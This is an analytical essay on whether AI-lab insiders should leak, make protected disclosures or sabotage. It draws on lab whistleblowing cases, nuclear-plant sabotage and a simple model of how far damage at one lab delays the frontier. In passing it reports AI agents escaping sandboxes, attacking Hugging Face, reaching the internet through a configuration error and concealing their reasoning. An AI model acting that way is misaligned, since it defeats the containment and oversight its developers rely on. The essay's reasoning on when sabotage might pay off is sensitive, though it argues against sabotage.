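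Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the start of December. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, conceding "a perception that we haven't done anything". But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new group on AI safety. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of frontier labs, to add audits of the use of AI to build better AI.

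National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and demands for documents in early 2027 but warns that new laws may have to wait. The Democrats have 56 Senate seats, so they need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need about 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than they have. After twelve weeks, it is too early to judge whether Coxon's warning will affect a law, but the attention he drew ended long before the politics became favourable.

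### What would have happened without him

Lawmakers had written or announced most of the proposals before Coxon resigned. In 2023, Thune and Klobuchar introduced the bill they were now revising. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the resignation. Two other House members cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced a bill on rogue agents on 9 September.

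Even the break-in may have influenced these bills less than the dates suggest. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that drew attention to it. This suggests that its sponsors had written much of the bill before the break-in. It was still in committee in late November.

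Amodei already held the view he set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* before Coxon resigned. In July he had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", along with his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories said the industry and governments might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, but that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. Coxon's resignation may still have led Amodei to publish sooner or write more forcefully.

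METR had meanwhile reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Readers could see from this that a lab had lost control of its agents, without relying on anyone's word about colleagues' private fears. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups gave both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act.

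Other insiders had already issued warnings in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote that the "world is in peril". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over its contract with the Pentagon. Neither departure set off a similar rush of bills, which suggests that personal sacrifice isn't enough to move Congress. Coxon's warning came after the break-in and METR's report, close to an election, and a senior colleague backed it almost at once. He seems to have understood that these circumstances mattered, since he wrote in his thread that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible.

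He probably did speed up events that week. Reuters linked the growing alarm in Washington to his resignation, which also prompted senior colleagues to say publicly how frightened they were. The thread seems to have added one more piece of evidence to an existing case for the Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, was already promoting it and called the thread "exhibit number 739."

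The most concrete change in the following months was that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give METR access. If Coxon hastened those agreements, he helped bring scrutiny without a leak. But OpenAI had let METR investigate the break-in before he resigned, so it might have agreed to something similar anyway.

### The publication of OpenAI's exit agreements

Disclosure at an AI lab has succeeded most clearly in a dispute over contracts. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox the exit agreements that had put Kokotajlo's shares at risk. Staff who signed were barred for life from criticising OpenAI and couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he hadn't known about the clause threatening them and was embarrassed by it.

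Four days later Vox published company documents that made Altman's answer harder to believe. In April 2023 he had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' shares, which gave OpenAI wide power to cancel the shares or block their sale. Other documents showed that OpenAI had given at least two departing employees only seven days to sign. On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI began telling former employees that it wouldn't cancel their shares and that most of them were free to criticise it.

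Someone probably leaked the documents to Vox, since they were confidential. But the story also involved a named person, Kokotajlo, who had taken a financial risk by refusing to sign and had said so openly. It is hard to say how much the leak and his refusal each contributed. Altman began to retreat before Vox published the documents, which suggests that the first article might have been enough to end the practice. The documents mainly made it hard for executives to present the clause as forgotten legal drafting.

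William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had meant to go quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who stayed. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he explains that the agreements destroyed his trust in the company. He saw that if OpenAI fired someone for objecting to a dangerous model, it could use that person's shares to stop them from telling the public or the government. He credits OpenAI with undoing the terms, but notes that it did so only after publicity and heavy pressure from inside and outside the company.

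Official interest followed over the summer. In June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter demanding the right to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues report that the signers objected to broad confidentiality agreements. In July, employees complained to the SEC, and five senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety and the agreements. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of OpenAI's contracts, and in September, Saunders testified at a Senate hearing. None of this is known to have led to a penalty.

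The leak of the exit agreements led one company to change its policy within a week. The agreements probably also helped persuade Grassley that the problem was real, and he introduced his AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, almost exactly a year after the first Vox article. The bill still hadn't passed by November 2026.

### Google and Project Maven

Google gave in to its staff over Project Maven and then gradually returned to the work they had opposed. Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping with it, after employees had argued about the project on an internal mailing list.

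That report relied on a leak, but much of the pressure that followed came from a petition. About 4,000 employees eventually signed it, asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. At the end of May, several news organisations published leaked emails that contradicted what managers had told staff. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had said the contract was worth $9 million. According to the emails, it was worth at least $15 million, and Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

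On 1 June Greene told employees that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

The leaks and the petition reinforced each other. Employees couldn't have organised against a project they had never heard of, and the emails gave them reason to distrust reassurances. But thousands had signed the petition before the emails came out. They also had leverage a lone leaker lacks, because Google needed its AI engineers and many of them could easily find other jobs. Google might well have made the same decision if the emails hadn't leaked.

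The military continued the project with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. The Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion the next year. Google's withdrawal kept its engineers out of the project for a time, which was part of what they had asked for, but it didn't end the use of AI to analyse drone footage.

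Google then became less tolerant of dissent. In November 2019 Pichai cut its weekly all-staff meetings to one a month, partly because people kept leaking what was said. That month the company fired four employees, some of whom had protested against its work with immigration authorities, and accused them of looking for and sharing documents they didn't need. A year later the federal labour board's lawyers accused Google of illegally spying on and firing workers who had organised. Maven explains only part of this change, because staff leaked other things between Maven and the firings, including plans for a censored search engine in China.

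In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it. Two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. According to IBTimes Australia, Turner resigned in June 2026 because DeepMind's new contract with the Pentagon didn't restrict autonomous weapons, which is close to what the Maven petitioners had feared.

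### When punishment backfires

An employer can also draw attention to a complaint by punishing the person who made it. In a 2006 article on repression and protest, the sociologist David Hess and the social scientist Brian Martin called this backfire. They argued that an attack on someone backfires only when people think it unjust and enough of them hear about it.

Martin described five ways powerful organisations try to prevent this. They hide what they did, discredit the target, reinterpret what happened, send the complaint to a slow official body, or frighten people into silence. OpenAI's exit agreements combined secrecy with a threat. Critics tried to discredit Coxon with articles such as Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). Google reinterpreted its firings as a matter of data security.

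The exit agreements fit the theory well because the scandal was about the punishment itself. Few people knew what Kokotajlo thought about advanced AI, but it was easy to understand why a company shouldn't take someone's shares for refusing to stay silent. Saunders became a public critic largely because OpenAI had tried to stop departing employees from criticizing it.

Backfire doesn't always help the original complaint. In 2001 the University of Wollongong in Australia, where Martin taught, dismissed the biologist Ted Steele after he publicly accused it of raising weak students' marks. Academics around the world protested and the courts sided with Steele, but the argument was more about whether the university could fire him than about the marks. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 had a similar effect. It led to headlines, such as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety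 researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and a letter from Congress, but most of the questions were about why the researchers had lost their jobs, not about models whose reasoning nobody can read.

Punishing a saboteur is unlikely to backfire on the company, because most people think it fair to fire and prosecute someone who deliberately damages an employer's work, even if they dislike the employer. The public would sympathize with the saboteur only if the punishment were wildly excessive. A leaker is more likely to win sympathy, especially if the leaked document shows that the company lied to the public or mistreated its staff.

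### Legality, evidence and lasting results

| Case | Legality | Evidence made public | Quick result | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Probably a leak, alongside an open refusal to sign | Contracts and company papers, some signed by executives | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week | Former staff are freer to speak, but the law is the same |
| Project Maven, 2018 | A lawful petition and resignations, plus leaks | Emails about the size of the contract | Google let the contract end and ruled out weapons work | The military programme grew elsewhere, and Google dropped its pledge in 2025 |
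| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Lawful | His account of what colleagues believed, which some of them confirmed | Senators and chief executives responded within days | No federal safety law by December, though evaluators got more access |

The table gives some support to the case for leaking. In both cases that involved leaks, the company made a definite decision, while Coxon, who broke no rule, mostly prompted statements. Frances Haugen's leak from Facebook, however, brought hearings on two continents but no quick changes to the company's products.

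The size of the demand probably explains these outcomes better than legality does. OpenAI had little to lose by giving up its exit terms, which were harming its reputation and recruiting once they became public. Google gave up one small contract and the hope of larger ones. Coxon wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would cost companies many billions of dollars and require governments to cooperate. No document has yet led to change on that scale, so we can't tell whether he would have got further with one.

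The results lasted longest where the company had little reason to reverse them. OpenAI would gain hardly anything by reviving a contract that made it look like a bully. But Google had a growing market to return to, and by 2025 its leaders could say that the world had changed. A safety measure that slows a lab's most profitable work would face the same kind of pressure as Google's from the day it was adopted.

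The kind of information leaked also matters. Neither the exit agreements nor the Maven emails helped anyone build a more dangerous model, so publishing them carried little of the direct risk of leaking a lab's designs or its test results on weapons. These cases support leaking evidence of misconduct more than they support leaking technical secrets.

### Whether anyone needed sabotage

None of these results depended on sabotage. Kokotajlo refused to sign a contract, thousands of Google employees signed a petition, and Coxon wrote a thread. Saunders, who has thought about the question more openly than most former lab employees, writes that he wouldn't condone anyone but a government sabotaging AI projects, and that he wouldn't condone a government doing it today either.

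This is weak evidence that sabotage could never bring scrutiny, because nobody is known to have tried it at a frontier lab for safety reasons. People have also helped start major inquiries by breaking the law. In March 1971, antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. The papers showed that the bureau had been spying on lawful political groups, and they contributed to the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies four years later. The burglars were outsiders and never faced charges. But the scrutiny came from the documents, and burning down the office would not have revealed the spying to the public.

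An insider might hope that staging a dramatic failure would frighten people more than any document. The Hugging Face break-in frightened people, and it persuaded many of them because investigators could trace it to the AI agents themselves. If an employee ever staged a failure to make the same point, a lab could suggest that the next real accident was staged too. Investigators would then have to rule out sabotage by their colleagues before anyone would listen to their findings about the model.

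## Whether sabotage would delay AI development

An employee who thinks the next model could kill people may sabotage it just to delay it, and might not care whether anyone pays attention. The aim would be to give researchers more time to make the model safe or legislators more time to act. Whether damage at one lab provides that time depends a great deal on the other labs, which keep working in the meantime.

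### One project, one company and the frontier

Sabotage that ruins a month's work on a training project delays that project by about a month. The company as a whole may lose much less time, because it can move people and computers to other projects while one team repairs the damage. The world's most advanced AI arrives later only if the sabotaged company was ahead of everyone else.

A simple model shows how much later. Suppose the leading lab loses time d, its nearest rival is g behind it, and both improve at the same steady rate. After the damage, the leader is d behind where it would have been, and the rival is still g behind that same point. Whichever of them is less far behind now sets the frontier, so:

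delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and g

| Lab that loses time | Time lost (d) | Leader's lead over its nearest rival (g) | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| The leader | 6 months | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| The second-placed lab | 6 months | 7 weeks | None |

The formula assumes that rivals keep working at the same pace. They might slow down, for example because they learn less from the leader's releases or stop to check their own systems for damage. A government takeover of lab security might slow every lab. But rivals might also speed up if the damaged lab's customers and frustrated engineers move to them. A delay much longer than g would require every close competitor to slow down too. One employee almost certainly couldn't cause that, though a law or an agreement between labs could.

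### A lead of about seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, a rate at which two points take about seven weeks. On these figures, a saboteur who set OpenAI back six months would have delayed the frontier by about seven weeks.

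The scores are too imprecise for us to rely much on that number. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for several earlier models are three to five points wide. That is wider than a two-point gap, so we can't even be sure which lab was ahead.

The answer also depends on which ability matters. In software engineering, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164, a lead of three points, or about ten weeks at the same rate of growth. Someone who mainly fears AI that builds better AI might care most about this ability, and damage at OpenAI wouldn't have delayed the top score at all.

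The lead also changes often. By November, both companies had newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of Epoch's index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index. With at least three companies this close, a saboteur would have to guess which will lead when the damage takes effect.

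All these scores are for released models, but labs use new models internally well before releasing them. In September OpenAI was already testing GPT-6.1 Astra. If that model was four points better than GPT-6 Astra, the real gap was six points, or about five months, assuming Anthropic had nothing new in preparation. There was no gap if Anthropic had an unreleased model just as good. An employee knows roughly how good her own lab's models are, but g also depends on a rival's unreleased models.

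An employee can sabotage only the lab she works for. Labs that take safety seriously probably employ more people who worry about AI, so safety-motivated sabotage is more likely to hit a relatively careful lab. If that lab's nearest rival is less careful, the damage could put the rival in the lead, which would be worse than no delay at all.

### Sabotage at two nuclear plants and a Chinese AI developer

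There is no confirmed case of sabotage at a frontier lab. The closest evidence comes from an accusation against an intern at an AI developer and from cases at two nuclear power stations, which are only analogies.

In December 1982 four bombs exploded at Koeberg, a nuclear power station under construction near Cape Town. The African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule in South Africa, claimed responsibility. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (Van Wyk, 2015) describes the attack as a strike against white South Africa and its security forces. The ANC also suspected that the plant was a cover for a nuclear weapons programme.

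It is unclear how long the bombing delayed the plant. An estimate at the time was up to ten months, with repairs costing 450 to 500 million rand, while a 1999 newspaper report gave 18 months. Engineering News' *Koeberg marks 30 years of operations as SA mulls new nuclear chapter* (2014) reports that the first reactor joined the grid on 4 April 1984 and the second began commercial operation in November 1985. The first date is less than 16 months after the attack, so the bombing can't have delayed that step by 18 months, though the longer figure might be right for the second reactor.

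Eskom, the state electricity company, finished the plant and was still running it 30 years later. Security at the site became stricter, and the government stepped up its raids on neighbouring countries that it suspected of sheltering its opponents. South Africa also went on to complete six nuclear devices. Van Wyk argues that the bombing confirmed the case for a nuclear deterrent to white South Africans, but also counts it as a major propaganda victory for the ANC.

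In August 2014 someone tampered with Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, and wrecked its steam turbine. The motive is unknown. The reactor was down for four and a half months and the repair cost €30 million, according to Energy Daily's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014). Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reports that the operator, Electrabel, also stood to lose €40 million a month in income. At that rate, it would have lost about €180 million over the whole shutdown.

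Investigators decided that an employee or subcontractor had sabotaged the reactor, but they never identified a suspect. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the plant then stopped letting people enter its most important areas alone. Electrabel's *Doel 4* mentions extra cameras, and psychological and social consequences for employees. The reactor restarted that December. The Brussels Times' *Doel 4 nuclear reactor officially reconnected to Belgium's electricity grid* (2025) reports that its owner reconnected it in October 2025 for another ten years.

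Neither Koeberg nor the other plant was competing with a rival project, but if an AI lab were sabotaged, a competitor could use the delay to take the lead. In that respect, the two cases probably overstate how much the same damage would delay frontier AI development.

TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sued a former doctoral intern for allegedly tampering with a model training project in June and July 2024. ByteDance says he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, and no report suggests that he was worried about safety. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern or to demand so much.

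ByteDance said the tampering had disrupted a research project but hadn't affected its official projects or the rest of its business. According to South China Morning Post (2024), it also rejected rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company had a reason to play down the damage in public, but the amount it claimed in court, where it had a reason to claim as much as it could, was also far below the rumoured cost. If its account is right, the tampering delayed one research project but not the company as a whole.

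### Delays that labs chose in 2026

Labs also stopped some of their own work in 2026, for about as long as a saboteur might hope to stop it. OpenAI did so first in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training for models that OpenAI planned to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

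In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before resuming training.

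The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The public therefore waited between two and seven weeks longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI had planned. Rojas also reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so shelving one version doesn't seem to have slowed the company much.

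Anthropic wrote on 31 August that for several weeks it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. At 15 points a year, stopping all progress for that long would set OpenAI back about one point on Epoch's index, and the real loss was probably smaller because other work continued. Outsiders could hardly detect a change that small in scores with intervals three to five points wide. Sabotage that caused an equal delay would have as small an effect, and engineers would spend the 25 days repairing damage, whereas in September they spent 11 days looking for ways a model could escape.

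People who think labs need a year or more to make AI safe have some reason to be unimpressed by these pauses. OpenAI decided when each one ended, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found. But sabotage at one lab wouldn't delay AI development by a year either, because rivals are only a few weeks behind.

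### A short delay at a decisive moment

The best reply on the saboteur's behalf is that a delay of a few weeks at the right time could matter more than a year's delay at another. For example, a lab might be about to let a new model run most of its research, while the model is hiding what it intends to do. If a colleague of the saboteur needed three more weeks to finish a test that would expose the model, and every rival were at least seven weeks behind, a three-week delay could prevent a catastrophe. The frontier formula does not rule this out.

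Faster progress could strengthen or weaken this argument. If the leading lab's AI speeds up only its own research, its lead may grow to many months, and damage to that lab would delay the frontier for longer. But if every lab speeds up, the same two-point gap represents less time. At 30 points a year, it would be about three and a half weeks, barely enough for the colleague to finish the test.

Recognising when sabotage would help is harder. The employee would have to be right that the model is as dangerous as she thinks, that her lab is about to do something it can't undo, and that her managers won't stop without her. She would also have to be right that no rival will take the same step during the delay, and that somebody will use the time to solve the problem. If she is 70% sure of the first, and 70% sure of each of the others given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that she is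 right about all five is only about 17%.

Her managers' intentions may be especially hard to judge. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model. Yet two employees had warned executives about monitoring months before the break-in, reportedly without success, and anyone who knew this in July could reasonably have concluded that the company would never slow down for safety.

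Evidence strong enough to identify a decisive moment would often persuade someone else too, such as a board member, a senior researcher or an outside evaluator with access to the lab. The saboteur's argument is most convincing when managers have seen the evidence and concealed it, and nobody outside can act in time. That could happen, since the AI Kill Switch Act is still only a bill. But an employee who sees only part of the company's work can easily mistake an ordinary disagreement for a cover-up, particularly if the lab has restricted what she can read.

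### How damage could make a model less safe

A lab that loses a month may cut safety testing to make up the time. Suppose it has planned twelve weeks of training and six weeks of testing before a launch date it has promised to customers. Sabotage then delays training by four weeks. If managers keep the date, they have only two weeks left for testing. Labs already face deadline pressure without sabotage, and it reportedly led OpenAI's executives to dismiss the two employees' warning.

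Even if managers postpone the launch, the lost time reduces their lead. A lab seven weeks ahead can spend seven weeks on extra testing and still release first, but after a three-week setback it can spend only four. A saboteur who wanted more time for safety work would have left less time for it. This matters less if the managers would never have spent their lead on safety, but such managers are also more likely to cut the tests.

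Damage could also change the model itself. Engineers may repair only the damage they notice, and researchers don't understand current models well enough to predict how a partly damaged one will behave. The lab might have to repeat safety tests the model had already passed, because the earlier results may no longer apply. Safety staff are the best qualified to run these tests, but investigators might be keeping them away from the model.

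The ANC said it consulted nuclear experts before the Koeberg attack to make sure the explosions wouldn't endanger civilians. They could answer because they understood reactors well and this one wasn't running yet. Nobody could offer a saboteur at an AI lab much assurance about what the repaired model would do. Belgium's nuclear regulator had to approve Doel 4's restart before it went back on the grid in 2025, but no American regulator has to approve a damaged AI model before the lab resumes training or releases it.

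## How much the prospect of backlash should count

An insider considering a leak has to weigh a chance of doing good against harms that fall mostly on other people, and she can't measure either. A formula can show her which of her beliefs the answer depends on, though it won't settle the question.

### A rule for comparing acts

net effect = pB − a(1 − k)L

Here p is the extra chance that the act brings useful scrutiny or delay, and B is the value of that scrutiny or delay. People blame the AI safety cause for the act with probability a, and L is the loss to safety work if they do. A share k of that loss would have come without the act. B and L have to be in the same unit, such as a year's work by a good safety team.

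The figures below are invented. In these figures, a leak is slightly more likely than a protected disclosure to bring scrutiny, but it is also more likely to bring blame, and the blame does more damage.

| Act | p | B | a | L | Net effect if k = 0.5 | Net effect if k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | 0.15 | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | +0.9 | +1.26 |
| Leak | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | −1.2 | +0.72 |
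| Sabotage | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 15 | −5.75 | −1.7 |

If k is 0.5, the leak gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 and loses 0.8 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.2. It breaks even when k is about 0.69, so two people who agree on everything else can disagree about leaking because only one of them thinks the crackdown was coming anyway. The protected disclosure does better than the leak until k passes 0.9. Sabotage has a low p because damage at one lab helps only if rivals don't catch up and somebody uses the time. Its net value stays negative until k is about 0.93.

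Changing p alone can reverse the ranking. Suppose the leaked document plainly shows that the company lied to the public, so p is 0.4 for the leak. Suppose also that the agency that would receive a protected disclosure has no staff to read it, so p is 0.05 for the disclosure. If k is 0.5, the leak scores +0.8 and the disclosure scores −0.1.

Someone who fears human extinction may want to set B at a million, but L rises too, because the work that backlash damages is also meant to prevent extinction. If both are 100,000 times larger, every result in the table is 100,000 times larger and keeps its sign, so the stakes alone can't justify a leak that was otherwise bad. She would need some reason to think that the act reduces the danger more than her colleagues' lost work would have.

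### What recent disclosures suggest about the numbers

Two disclosures in late 2026 show how much p and a can vary. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. On his reading, the government could have halted a model's training only if the commerce secretary convinced one court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. After fierce criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part limiting states' powers, though Wiblin thinks the changes it offered still wouldn't let a state halt training.

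Conditions for this leak were about as favourable as they get. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Anthropic had shown the draft to outsiders, so the leaker may not have been an employee. The draft contained no technical secrets, so a and L were probably both low. A protected disclosure would have been useless, because proposing a weak law isn't illegal.

In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of which had concealed how they reached their answers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Brian Schatz quickly called for action. It isn't clear how much of the information was confidential or whether any source had permission to talk. With that many sources, investigators would struggle to single anyone out, but the risk of backlash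 might still be high because managers would know that worried employees in general were talking.

Readers' existing opinions also affect a. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people would interpret the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. Condemning an act doesn't reduce a to zero. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the alleged threat to OpenAI's offices in 2025 raised doubts about whether to build an activist movement, even though Stop AI and PauseAI had condemned violence. The suspect was an outsider, so this case is only an analogy.

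### What lab staff have argued

The fullest published argument about leaking by people at the labs followed that open letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's most disputed request, that companies not punish staff who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that if there were an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, employees should use it first.

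Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought this was a serious mistake. In a reply collected in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he argued that lab leaders had long tolerated public warnings from their staff as long as the staff kept confidential information confidential, and that the letter put this arrangement at risk. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later use what they heard against a launch. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues did invite her to discuss launches, knowing she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

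Askell and Achiam may disagree less than it appears. Askell was describing objections she made inside the company, where L is small, while Achiam was mostly worried about employees who take information outside.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, stressed how little the public can check. An employee who notices a company breaking its own safety commitments may have nobody to tell except the company. According to thezvi, two other signers saw the request partly as a way to get good internal channels built, since a company has little reason to build them if it faces no consequences for not having them. The formula leaves out this benefit because it is applied to one act at a time. The benefit also depends on restraint, because a company can't prevent leaks by listening to employees who would leak anyway.

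Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, took a middle position. He supported the letter's other requests but thought a promise not to punish leakers would do more harm than good. He wrote that in a true emergency, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. The threat of dismissal would discourage frivolous leaks, but dismissing the leaker wouldn't compensate the people who suffer from the backlash.

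Nobody in this exchange defended sabotage. Published arguments for it by lab staff are hard to find, and it would be wrong to present the question as a debate between two camps.

### If labs are tightening control anyway

OpenAI was already recruiting someone to investigate insiders before it fired two alleged leakers in 2024, and labs have commercial reasons to keep secrets. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a lab might not publish even its safety work because it wants an advantage over competitors, lacks the time, or fears that the findings could be misused. The paper cites limited anecdotal evidence from current and former employees that some safety research stays unpublished, partly because of concerns about public relations. If most secrecy has causes like these, k might be 0.8 or more, and the leak in the table would be worthwhile.

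However, k differs between kinds of loss. Suppose 5 of the leak's 8 units of loss come from controls against theft, and 90% of that loss would have happened anyway (k = 0.9). The other 3 come from restrictions on internal debate and outside contacts, and only 20% of that loss would have happened anyway (k = 0.2). The leak is then responsible for 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9 units. Multiplying by a gives 2.32, slightly more than the 2 units the leak gains. The losses that matter most to safety staff probably have the lowest k.

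Scrutiny, like a crackdown, might have come without the leak, so anyone who discounts the harm for that reason should consider discounting the benefit too. An insider could easily set p at 0.2 because she expects a 20% chance of hearings after her leak, even though half of that chance existed without it. Correcting p to 0.1 reduces the leak's gain to 1 unit and the result at k = 0.8 from +0.72 to −0.28. Most of the bills that Congress discussed after Jacob Coxon's resignation predated it.

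### Whether fear of backlash would justify silence about anything

If an employee should keep quiet whenever speaking might make managers warier of people like her, she could justify silence about almost any danger. This worry comes up in a debate about lawful speech. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urge lab employees who would prefer a ban on advanced AI to say so publicly.

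Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in the discussion of *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that he didn't think a ban was politically feasible. He expected a public call for one to either go unnoticed or annoy people at the lab and reduce his influence there. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a global halt, replied that hiding one's views to keep influence was "not necessarily wrong" but seemed "really sketchy". He argued that world leaders look to the labs for signs of danger, and that governments never respond if everyone there stays quiet.

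Soares has found a gap in the formula, which treats doing nothing as worth zero. If silence reassures policymakers, it might be worth −1.5, and then even the leak, at −1.2, is better than silence. But the protected disclosure, at +0.9, is much better than both. The formula supports silence about a danger only when every way of raising it scores worse than silence, and lawful ways usually do less harm. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion called the world's approach to AI reckless, and said that people could express such views inside the company without much penalty, though this might not be true elsewhere. Lawful speech can also bring scrutiny to labs. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, cited a public warning by current and former OpenAI staff when they questioned Sam Altman in 2024.

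A harder problem is that the employer partly decides how large L is. If a company threatens to punish a whole team for one member's report to a regulator, L for a protected disclosure might rise from 4 to 12. The net effect at k = 0.5 would then fall from +0.9 to −0.3, so the threat would succeed in turning the calculation against reporting. An employee who always gives in to such threats encourages companies to make more of them.

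Employees should weigh a threat against lawful reporting differently from a predictable response to a real breach. A company that punishes a team for a protected disclosure is doing what whistleblower laws are meant to prevent, and employees have good reason to report anyway, so that the company gains nothing from the threat. But a company that checks its systems after sabotage is taking a sensible precaution, not blackmailing anyone, and the saboteur has to count the disruption among the harms of her act.

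### Who makes the estimates

Many of the people who warn about backlash benefit from calm relations with the labs. Achiam worked for OpenAI, Nanda works for Google, and evaluators need labs to keep inviting them. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, which defends cooperating with AI companies, concedes that people who do so can become too friendly to them. It argues that moderates spend their time persuading well-informed people who understand the companies, while radicals mostly address a public that knows little about the subject.

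An informed audience will catch technical mistakes, and people who attend a lab's meetings know how its managers react when they feel betrayed, which outsiders mostly have to guess. But people this close to a company may also share its assumptions about how much trouble a leak causes.

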